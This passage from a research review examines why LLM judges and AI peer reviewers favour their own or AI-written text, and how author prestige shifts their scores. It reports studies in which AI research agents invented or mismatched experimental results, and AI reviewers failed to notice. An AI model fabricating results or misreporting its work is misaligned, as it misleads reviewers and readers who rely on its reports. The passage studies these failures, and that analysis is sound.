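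A model can be confident about the next word without preferring the text, and G. and Lindsey did not test whether this confidence affects scores. The closest evidence comes from the rubric study by Pombal and colleagues, which compared how often judges wrongly passed their own failures with how often they wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The researchers asked each of nine open models whether it had written each output, then split the model's own outputs by its answer. On programming tasks, the ratio of the first error rate to the second was 1.88 for programs that a judge claimed as its own and 0.72 for those it said it had not written. On instruction-following, the ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09. The programming result fits self-recognition well, but it has the same ambiguity as before, because a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a good one may be more willing both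 to pass it and to claim it.

### Familiarity

A judge might favour its own text without any sense of whose it is, simply because the text is easy for it to predict. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. To calculate it, a model reads a text word by word (strictly, in pieces that may be shorter than a word) and records the probability it gave to each word before seeing it. For a text of n words:

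perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the words of "The results show" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If the last word were "evince", with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 20. The meaning has barely changed, but a judge that rewards familiar text would prefer the first version.

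Language models generate text by choosing words to which they assign high probability, so their own output tends to have low perplexity for them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that this explains self-preference. They tested eight models as judges on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

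To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. They needed the human comparison because low-perplexity, or predictable, prose may also be clearer, and a judge would then be right to favour it. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers when the gap in perplexity was the same. In later tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

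The largest gap in this evidence is that Wataoka and colleagues didn't test their explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the most bias, because they couldn't obtain its word probabilities. One of their results also fits the explanation poorly. The open model OASST-Pythia favoured predictable answers more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, yet it slightly underrated its own.

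Pombal and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by comparing outputs of similar perplexity. They sorted the outputs each judge assessed into four equal groups by perplexity and recalculated the ratio of error rates within each group. If familiarity explained everything, the ratio should have fallen to about 1. In the most predictable group it was 0.94 for instruction-following, 1.03 for medical conversations and 1.48 for programming. Familiarity could therefore account for the instruction-following result and nearly all of the medical one, but probably not the programming one. The test is rough, since a judge's own text may still be more predictable than the other texts in the same group. The less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

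Perplexity also explains only part of judges' preferences in general. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges choosing between answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

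Familiarity could still matter a great deal for papers. Text can be hard to predict because the wording is unusual, the idea is new or the field is obscure. A judge that penalised high perplexity might therefore mark down original work even if no model had written any of the competing papers, though none of these experiments tested this.

### A shared taste for AI text

Models might also favour AI text whichever model wrote it. They learn from similar data, and developers train some models on the output of others, so they could end up with similar preferences in writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for this using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a human-written description, and five models each wrote another. For the papers, the models read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract about as long as the original.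 The same five models then chose between the human and AI descriptions of each item, seeing each pair in both orders. For papers, they chose which one to recommend for a literature review.

Thirteen research assistants made the same choices for descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing which were AI-written.

| Item | Model that wrote the description | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
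|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People and models had opposite preferences for products, but both preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts, so some of the models' preference for those abstracts may have been a response to better writing. The models preferred them more often than people did, by 17 percentage points, and this gap is the evidence of bias. It depends on the human comparison, which Laurito and colleagues call preliminary. Six research assistants judged each type of item, and experienced reviewers might have chosen differently.

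Because the same five models wrote and judged the descriptions, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, could also reanalyse 21,828 of the choices to test whether each model especially favoured its own. The method extends the two-by-two contrast to five judges and five authors.

Żatuchin found little sign of an own-model premium. It was +1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and +5.4 for films, or +1.9 combined (95% confidence interval −0.8 to +4.6). To check whether chance could explain the combined premium, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five authors. Seventeen of them produced a premium at least as large as the real matching did. A model favoured its own descriptions more than the other judges did in only four of 15 cases. By contrast, all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of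 the time.

Treating every choice as independent evidence would have reversed this conclusion, making the combined premium look highly significant. But results for the same judge and author could vary a lot between runs. In the worst case, GPT-3.5's preference for GPT-4's film summaries ranged from 54% to 70%, largely because it often failed to give a valid answer. Collecting thousands more choices from the same five models does little to address this variation, so testing more models is the better remedy.

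The study would very probably have detected a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one below about 4. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and has a commercial interest in whether models share the same preferences. But the data are public, so others can repeat the calculations.

The null result seems to conflict with the medical study in the previous section, where all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. The difference may be due to the newer models in the medical study or to the type of text. Laurito's product descriptions and abstracts restated facts supplied to the models, while a medical answer contains the model's own recommendation. A judge may favour such an answer because the content matches what it would have answered itself. Żatuchin makes this point about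 an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one AI-written passage. The own-model premium was 14.8 points, but a passage written by a model usually contains the answer that model would have given anyway.

Agreement can't be the whole explanation either. In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, each model's selections reflected its own preferences so clearly that a simple classifier could identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet on average, judges showed almost no preference for their own selections. If agreement does matter, a paper whose ideas came from the reviewer's model could have an advantage that a paper the model only polished would lack.

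### Labels

Chae and colleagues found that an "own" label raised the scores of story selections, then repeated the experiment on research proposals. Ten models each wrote nine proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote all 90 in a uniform style. The ten models scored the proposals without labels. The researchers then paired each judge's own proposals with others it had given similar overall scores. The judge scored both proposals again, sometimes labelled "your own" and sometimes labelled as another language model's.

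Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, its novelty score by 0.24 and its excitement score by 0.21. The label lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. Who actually wrote the proposal made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence against self-preference because the researchers had deliberately paired proposals that the judge already rated about equally. Any preference for its own text would have affected those earlier ratings, so the pairing would have largely removed it from the comparison.

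In the story experiment, all ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled "own" than when they were labelled "other". Compared with their scores when there was no label, six judges raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own", while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other".

These results show that a judge's score could change if it believes a text is its own. The self-recognition theory also requires the judge to form that belief without a label, which the results don't show. Panickssery and colleagues had run a similar test, swapping the labels on pairs of summaries. In one collection of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect in the other collection, or on Llama 2.

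A conference can avoid the problem by leaving such labels out of its prompts. A statement that the authors used AI would not normally identify the reviewing model as the writer. The risk is greater when an automated research system uses the same model to write a paper and then review it, because the conversation may show that the model wrote the paper.

### Which cause matters most for papers

A shared preference for AI text is the most worrying cause for ordinary peer review because it applies even when the author and reviewer use different models. Suppose each picks at random from the same five models, so that their choices match one time in five. A 0.4-point preference for a model's own text would then raise the average score of AI-written papers by 0.08 points, while a shared 0.4-point preference for AI text would raise it by the full 0.4.

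An own-model premium is more serious when a conference reviews every paper with one model and authors know or can guess which. They could then have that model write or polish their papers. They would have a reason to do so if the premium came from self-recognition or agreement, but the choice of model would matter less if it came from a shared taste.

To tell the causes apart, researchers could take human-written papers, have several models rewrite each one without changing its claims, and have the same models score every version. Experts would need to rate the versions too, since some rewrites will be clearer than the originals. The causes predict different results:

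| Cause | Expected scores for versions that experts rate equally |
|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Each judge favours its own rewrite over others of equal perplexity, until paraphrasing makes it unrecognisable |
| Familiarity | Scores rise as perplexity falls, and authorship makes no difference at equal perplexity |
| Shared taste beyond familiarity | All judges favour every model's rewrite over the human original, even at equal perplexity |
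| Labels | Scores change with the stated author while the text stays the same |

In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting both answers in a single style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin's summary. This suggests that wording accounts for much of the preference. The full experiment would be harder to run on closed models, because their developers may not release the word probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Researchers could use an open model's probabilities instead, but text that is familiar to one model may be less familiar to another.

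## Whether AI reviewers score AI-written papers higher

Models preferred AI-written descriptions and abstracts to human ones when choosing between short texts, which suggests that AI reviewers might also favour AI-written papers. Two studies of full papers reached opposite conclusions. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, reported that AI reviewers score AI-written papers well above human ones. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed real conference reviews and concluded that the apparent favouritism is mostly leniency towards weak papers, whether people or AI wrote them. The studies measured different things, and both conclusions are less certain than they sound.

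### A simulated conference

Li and colleagues built one AI agent to write papers and another to review them. They collected 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and gave each paper's keywords to the writing agent. Using DeepSeek models, the agent searched the literature, chose an idea and planned experiments. It then predicted the results instead of running the experiments, and wrote a paper around its predictions.

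The reviewing agent used DeepSeek-R1 to play three reviewers, the authors and an area chair. Each reviewer scored the paper from 1 to 10, read a rebuttal and scored it again, and the area chair added a seventh score. A paper was accepted if the seven scores averaged at least 6.

The AI-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human-written papers 5.94. When two papers shared the same keywords, the AI-written one scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human-written one in 26%. Although the averages differed by only 0.27 points, 78% of the AI-written papers were accepted, compared with 49% of the human-written ones. Many scores must have been close to the acceptance threshold, where a small bias changes many decisions.

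To check whether the AI-written papers were better, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps. The AI-written papers in these pairs averaged 6.5 and the human papers 5.68. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science, seven of whom had reviewed before, chose the better paper without knowing which was AI-written. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI-written one in 33.3%.

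With two judgements per pair, those percentages mean 17 votes to 10, with three ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the vote doesn't show that people prefer the human papers. It does suggest that the AI reviewer's gap of 0.8 points overstated the difference in quality. But a reviewer's errors are likely to be largest where the gaps are widest, so the other 85 pairs might have shown better agreement. On the other hand, the researchers had removed figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise them, which probably made those papers less convincing.

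Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to style. The AI-written papers were shorter, with a more varied vocabulary and longer words, and human papers scored higher after a model had polished them. This is evidence that AI reviewers prefer AI text, but the AI-written papers also had an advantage unrelated to style, because invented results can be made as tidy as the writer wants, and a reviewer who sees only the manuscript is unlikely to notice that they are invented.

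Li and colleagues also report a bias against papers about problems such as risk, unfairness and adversarial attacks. Among human papers, those with more negative words in the abstract ("bias", "threat", "failure") tended to score lower. Among AI-written papers, scores rose with the number of such words, and the abstracts stayed positive in tone. The researchers infer that the reviewer penalises negative framing more than the topics themselves.

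The evidence that this pattern reflects a bias is thin. Li and colleagues had a model revise the rejected papers in response to the AI reviews and resubmitted them for up to five rounds. All the AI-written papers passed the AI review after at most two revisions, while 5% of the human-written papers never passed, and papers on critical topics were common among the low-scoring papers. But the original ICLR reviewers had given the papers that never passed only about 5 out of 10, and ICLR had accepted just one of them, so the AI reviewer was mostly agreeing with the human reviewers when it kept rejecting them.

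### Real reviews and an apparent bias

Sharma and colleagues used more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Their detector estimates the share of model-written text in a document from its word frequencies. They classed a paper or review as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%, and as human otherwise. The AI-assisted reviews therefore range from human opinions polished by a model to reviews written entirely by one.

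These are the average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a ten-point scale:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Both kinds of reviewer gave AI-assisted papers lower scores than human papers. But scores in AI-assisted reviews were higher than in other reviews, by 0.25 points for human papers and 0.63 for AI-assisted ones, a difference of 0.38 points. A regression that controlled for research area gave nearly the same estimate, 0.376 (95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.532).

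This two-by-two contrast works only if, for each type of paper, both types of reviewer judge papers of the same quality, which may not be true here. If the AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews were better than the other AI-assisted papers, the contrast would be positive even without favouritism.

Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at the 10,945 papers that had received at least one human review and one AI-assisted review. For each paper, they subtracted the average human rating from the average AI-assisted rating. The difference averaged 0.244 points for human papers and 0.340 for the 405 AI-assisted papers, so the apparent favouritism fell from 0.38 to 0.096 points (one-tailed p = 0.058).

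Nearly all of the fall came from the AI-assisted papers, whose gain dropped from 0.63 to 0.34, while the gain for human papers barely changed. Most of the original 0.38 therefore seems to have come from comparing different papers.

### Leniency towards weak papers

To explain what remained, Sharma and colleagues sorted papers by quality, measured by the rating in one randomly chosen human review of each paper. They left that review out of the comparison. When its rating was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on average than human reviews did. The gap nearly disappeared for better papers.

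AI-assisted papers were also more often weak. They made up 6.2% of the papers in the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of those in the highest, where the held-out rating was 8 or more. A reviewer who is generous to all weak papers will therefore appear to favour AI-assisted ones.

The group sizes make it possible to check how much this explains. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers fell in the lowest group, compared with 27.5% of the human papers. Suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every paper in that group and nothing to the rest:

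average gain for AI-assisted papers = 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23

average gain for human papers = 0.275 × 0.45 = 0.12

The reviewer in this example ignores who wrote the paper, yet the gap is still 0.11 points. That is enough to account for the 0.096-point gap found within papers, but it is less than a third of the original 0.38. Leniency explains the within-paper gap well, while unidentified differences between papers explain most of the original one.

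Other evidence also suggests that models overrate weak papers. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. It inflated the ratings of papers that people had rated low and came closer to human ratings on the better ones, although the researchers had told it to be critical and given it example papers for each score.

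### Problems with the leniency explanation

One held-out review is a noisy measure of quality, since about half of the variation in human scores comes from individual reviewers' opinions. A strong paper ends up in the lowest group if its held-out reviewer was hostile. The groups were also uneven. Among papers with a held-out rating of 3 or lower, human reviewers still scored the AI-assisted ones about a point below the human-written ones. Either the AI-assisted papers in that group were worse, or human reviewers marked them down for sounding like a chatbot.

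The second possibility affects the whole analysis, because human reviewers who dislike AI-sounding prose would produce a positive contrast even if AI-assisted reviewers were neutral.

The regressions within each quality group also fit the explanation badly. If leniency towards weak papers caused the effect, it should mostly disappear among papers of similar quality. Instead, the extra gain for AI-assisted papers was about 0.1 points in the lowest group, 0.5 in the middle and 0.2 at the top, and statistically significant only in the middle. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this when they present the results, but in their closing discussion they attribute the effect primarily to lower-quality papers.

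Those regressions compare different papers, however, so they have the same weakness as the original 0.38. Comparing reviews of the same paper gives a less worrying picture:

| Held-out human rating | AI-assisted papers | Extra gain for AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 66 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 65 | −0.09 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | +0.37 |

None of these differences is significant, and the largest rests on 29 papers. Weighted by the number of AI-assisted papers, they average 0.05 points.

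A null result from samples this small does not rule out a modest bias. Sharma and colleagues give no margin of error for the overall figure of 0.096. If the difference between the two kinds of review has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across papers, the 95% interval would be roughly −0.05 to +0.24.

Accepted papers offer another test, because AI-assisted reviews showed little leniency towards good papers. Most of the NeurIPS papers in the data were also accepted, since NeurIPS makes few rejected papers public. The within-paper difference was +0.12 for accepted ICLR papers, +0.27 at NeurIPS 2024 and +0.15 at NeurIPS 2025, where the scale had only six points. Each result could easily be chance (one-tailed p = 0.16, 0.14 and 0.10), but all three are positive, and combining them gives a p-value of about 0.03. A regression on the NeurIPS 2025 data also found a significant extra gain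 of 0.18 points (p = 0.031), although the main text describes the NeurIPS results as null.

This is weak evidence that AI reviewers slightly favour AI-assisted papers for reasons other than leniency. It is based on 189 such papers, and the p-value combines results that Sharma and colleagues analysed separately.

The detector classed only 3.3% of ICLR 2025 papers as AI-assisted, and its training examples of AI text came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. If it missed many papers written with Claude or Gemini, those papers were counted in the human group, which would make any real favouritism look smaller. The detector also can't identify which model an author or reviewer used, so the study can't test whether AI reviewers give higher scores to papers written with their own model.

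### Reviews written entirely by a model

A reviewer who uses AI may lower the model's score or ignore it. To see how a model scores papers on its own, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review samples of papers from the three 2025 conferences. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews.

GPT-4o rated almost every ICLR paper 6 or 7, whatever its quality. This score compression makes the ratings close to useless for choosing papers, and it can also look like favouritism. Suppose a reviewer gives every paper 6.5. In the table above, human reviewers gave AI-assisted papers an average of 4.15 and human papers 5.12, so this reviewer's ratings would be 2.35 points higher than theirs for AI-assisted papers and 1.38 points higher for human papers. It would appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.97 points even though it gives every paper the same score.

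GPT-4o's actual ratings exceeded human ratings by 2.25 points for AI-assisted ICLR papers and 1.62 for human-written ones, a difference of 0.63 (p = 0.002). This difference vanished among accepted ICLR papers (−0.04) and was close to zero at NeurIPS (+0.03) and ICML (+0.02), where nearly all of the available papers had been accepted. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's apparent favouritism came from compression, a problem that comparing reviews of the same paper does nothing to prevent.

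People who used models gave more informative ratings than GPT-4o did alone, but their reviews matched the final decision slightly less often than human reviews did (73.8% compared with 77.7%). For papers with a held-out rating of 5, nearly all the mismatched reviews favoured a paper the conference rejected.

Newer models don't all share GPT-4o's pattern. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared models from three companies, and all the models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Gemini generally gave the highest ratings, while the OpenAI and Claude models rated rejected papers much as people did but rated the best papers lower. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models and found that Gemini, Qwen and Llama models overrated papers by up to 2.43 points, while GPT-5.4 underrated them. An explanation that depends on AI reviewers overrating papers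 may therefore not apply to a model that gives low ratings.

AI review scores remain somewhat compressed in practice. Baumann and colleagues compared average review scores for random pairs of ICLR 2026 papers, one accepted and one rejected. The accepted paper had the higher average about 82% of the time with human reviews and about 71% of the time with AI-generated reviews. The comparison favours human reviews somewhat, because area chairs may have given them more weight when deciding which papers to accept.

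### Meta-reviews

Area chairs could add their own bias when they use AI to write the meta-review. Sharma and colleagues estimated that about 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews were AI-assisted. After accounting for each paper's average rating, the spread of its ratings and its research area, they found that AI-assisted meta-reviews were associated with about 24% higher odds of acceptance. That would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%.

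The reported margin of error is implausibly small. The effect is 0.214 on the log-odds scale, and a regression on about 19,000 papers can't estimate it to within 0.01. The margin should be at least 0.06, though the effect would probably still be significant.

The generosity doesn't seem to come from the model itself. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide on each, it accepted 44, while the area chairs had accepted 107. The area chairs had also accepted all 44 of those papers, but GPT-4o rejected many borderline ones. Area chairs who used a model were evidently not just copying its decisions. They may already have been more lenient, or they may have used a model to write acceptances, which need less argument, and written rejections themselves.

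### Why the two headlines differ

Li and colleagues asked whether AI-written papers score higher than human papers, while Sharma and colleagues asked whether AI-assisted papers lose fewer points when the reviewer also uses AI. AI-assisted papers can lose fewer points with AI-assisted reviewers and still score below human papers. At ICLR, they scored 0.97 points below human papers with human reviewers and 0.59 points below with AI-assisted reviewers.

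Pangram makes a related mistake about ICLR 2026. It found that submissions with more AI text received lower scores and presented this as the opposite of what self-preference studies had found. But a raw correlation can't rule out a bias toward AI text, because a reviewer can overrate AI-written papers and still score them below human-written ones if the AI-written papers are bad enough.

The simulated papers also differed from real AI-assisted papers. They came from a system that was designed to produce complete, polished manuscripts and was free to make up results. Many real AI-assisted papers presumably come from people whose research was weak for other reasons.

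A different set of AI-written papers produced a different ranking. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents each run experiments and write 39 computer-science papers. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript, then scored these papers and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025.

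| Papers | Average AI score | Share the AI reviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | 76% |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% |

The AI reviewer did not state verdicts in a standard form, so Zhang and colleagues inferred them from the wording of each review. These verdicts were harsher on every group of AI-written papers than on human-written papers that ICLR had rejected. The AI reviewer's average scores were less clear, partly because they differed by only 0.25 points between accepted and rejected human-written papers, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers' scores of the same papers.

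Even these scores were probably too high. Zhang and colleagues inspected all 117 AI-written papers along with their code and logs, and judged that none reached the standard of a top conference. In 31% of Claude Code's papers and 77% of Kimi Code's, the reported results or methods did not match the files. The inspectors knew that agents had written the papers, but that knowledge doesn't change whether a number matches the results file. An AI reviewer can therefore overrate AI-written papers without preferring their style, because it never checks whether the experiments happened.

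### When the same models write and review

Testing for an own-model premium requires knowing which model wrote each paper and which one reviewed it. Li and colleagues provide a partial test, because DeepSeek wrote all their AI-written papers and they repeated some of the reviews with other models. On three of the ten topics, the DeepSeek reviewer scored the AI-written papers 0.26 points above the human ones. GPT-4o scored them 0.18 points higher and a small Gemini model 0.35. DeepSeek's preference was therefore no stronger than the average of the other two, about 0.27. This result, like Żatuchin's analysis of abstracts, fits a preference shared across models better than an own-model premium.

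Zhang and colleagues went further by having each of their three agents review all 117 papers, with access to the code and logs. These are the average scores on a ten-point scale:

| Reviewer | Claude Code papers | Codex papers | Kimi Code papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the differences mostly reflect how strict each reviewer is. Every group of papers got its lowest score from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code. Kimi Code also rated its own papers below those of the other two agents.

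Strictness certainly dominates, but it can hide a preference. Agents gave their own papers 4.5 on average, compared with about 4.0 for papers by other agents. The two-by-two contrast for each pair of agents gives the sum of their premiums:

Claude Code + Codex = (4.6 − 4.0) − (2.9 − 3.9) = 1.6

Codex + Kimi Code = (3.9 − 1.9) − (5.7 − 5.0) = 1.3

Claude Code + Kimi Code = (4.6 − 3.2) − (6.2 − 5.0) = 0.2

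Solving the three equations gives an own-model premium of 1.35 points for Codex, 0.25 for Claude Code and −0.05 for Kimi Code. Codex has by far the largest premium, although it is the strictest reviewer and appears in the table to favour its own papers least. Claude Code and Kimi Code both rated Claude Code's papers about half a point above Codex's, while Codex rated its own papers a full point above Claude Code's.

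This could have an innocent explanation. In the human inspection, only 5% of Codex's papers had results or methods that did not match the files, far fewer than for the other agents. A reviewer that marked down such mismatches heavily would have good reason to rank Codex's papers first. But the inspectors judged that 41% of Codex's papers had too few or too narrow experiments, compared with 26% of Claude Code's, so Codex's ranking wasn't clearly right. An agent may apply similar standards when it writes and when it reviews, in which case its own papers would do well even if it couldn't recognise its own prose.

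Three models are also too few for a firm conclusion. Three reviewers can be matched to three authors in only six ways, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, even though the real matching gives the highest premium.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research led by AI, provides better data. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reviewed all 253 complete submissions on a six-point scale. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 2.73 points, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", although the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results.

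GPT models contributed to 62.5% of the accepted papers, but GPT-5's harshness is not evidence against its favouring papers written by its own model. A strict reviewer can still be less strict with those papers, as Codex may have been. Bianchi and colleagues do not break the scores down by the model that wrote each paper. Someone could do this because the submissions and reviews are public, although more than a quarter of the accepted papers credited several models.

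A better test would also include more models. Żatuchin calculated that a study with five models would need 3,000 choices between human and AI-written texts for each pairing of author and judge, while a study with eight models would need 200. Either study would have about an 85% chance of detecting a premium of 5 percentage points.

AI reviewers can overrate papers that a model wrote from start to finish, especially when they can't check the experiments, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the writing. If AI-assisted reviewers at real conferences are more generous to AI-assisted papers, the difference is probably no more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The evidence that AI reviewers favour papers by their own model is a large score premium for one of three agents, which could plausibly have a cause other than favouritism. That is a reason to test an AI reviewer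 on papers from several known models before a conference uses it, but it doesn't show that such a premium is common in reviews of full papers.

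## What happens when one detail of a paper is changed

Studies of real reviews are hard to interpret because the papers differ in quality. A controlled audit avoids this problem by having an AI reviewer score two versions of the same paper that differ in a single detail, such as the authors' university. Any difference in score must come from that detail or from the ordinary variation between two reviews.

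### Separating an effect from noise

An AI reviewer may score the same paper differently on a second reading, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. For any one paper:

difference in score = effect of the changed detail + re-review noise

The noise is about as likely to be positive as negative, so it shrinks when researchers average over many papers. If it has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 150 papers has a standard error of 1/√150 ≈ 0.08 points, and an effect of 0.16 points or more would be distinguishable from the noise. Researchers can also measure the noise directly by having the reviewer read the unchanged version twice.

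The method comes from studies of hiring, in which researchers send employers similar job applications under different names. An employer would notice the same CV arriving twice, so those studies have to use different CVs. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so researchers can submit an identical paper thousands of times. They can then measure the effect on that paper very precisely, but they still need to test many papers to draw conclusions about papers in general.

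### Author identity

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, about ten articles from the journal *PNAS*. They attributed each article to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford, and a much less prestigious public university near each. The model played an editor and then a specialist reviewer, scoring the article out of 100 and recommending whether to reject it.

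Articles from the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences. For the editor's scores, this result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Effects on rejection were smaller, and most were not significant after the correction. One exception was a combined effect of gender and prestige. Compared with men, women fared worse at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, in both reviewer scores and rejections.

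Naming an author at all lowered the reviewer's rate of recommending rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate of roughly 7%. This figure is less certain than one would expect from 402,500 responses, because only 500 responses to each prompt were about a paper with no author named. The effect amounts to eight or nine rejections among those 500.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested far more papers, 126 that ICLR 2025 had accepted and 126 it had rejected. Nine models reviewed each paper with the listed affiliation changed among eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. All nine favoured the highly ranked universities, but most ratings did not change. For accepted papers, GPT-4o-mini gave the highly ranked university a better rating in 15.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 6.2%, with ties in the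 rest. The gap was widest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (25.2% against 7.4%) and close to zero for Llama 3.1 70B (1.7% against 1.1%).

The bias looked much larger on a second measure, the "soft" rating. Macharla Vasu and colleagues calculated it by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to a rating of 6 and a 40% probability to a 7. Its ordinary rating is 6 and its soft rating is 6.40. If naming a famous university changes the probabilities to 58% and 42%, the ordinary rating is still 6, but the soft rating rises to 6.42. On this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the highly ranked university in 56.8% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27.7%.

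The researchers suggest that training may have taught the models to hide a preference they still have. A simpler explanation is that small shifts of any kind don't show up in whole-number ratings. A shift of 0.02 points also counts the same as a shift of a full point in the percentages, so they show that the preference is consistent but not that it is large.

Status had some effect on decisions. The model QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of the papers that had been rejected when they came from a highly ranked university and 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one, a difference of five papers out of 126. It rejected 3.2% of the papers that had been accepted when they came from the highly ranked university and 7.9% when they came from the lower-ranked one, a difference of six papers.

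The models also favoured senior researchers over undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications at leading venues over authors with none. Gender effects were smaller, and their direction varied between models. Some reviews stated the bias openly, and one included the line "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

According to Howell and colleagues, an earlier experiment with more than 1,000 economics papers, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), also found higher ratings for authors from elite institutions. But Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no prestige effect when two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026.

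| Author information | Qwen's average score | Pixtral's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.43 | 7.11 |
| High-prestige university | 7.44 | 7.13 |
| Low-prestige university | 7.38 | 7.08 |

These results conflict less than they seem to. If every changed rating in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues moved by one point, GPT-4o-mini's average preference was about 0.09 points (15.3% − 6.2%). The same calculation for the other eight models gives between 0.005 and 0.18 points. The models in Alharbi's study scored papers from high-prestige universities 0.05 to 0.06 points above those from low-prestige ones, which is within that range.

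Alharbi's AI reviewers also had little room to show a bias, because their scores barely varied with paper quality. When they read only the text, their average scores for clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances all fell between 7.0 and 7.2, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. The low-prestige universities were invented, so the models had no reputation to associate with them.

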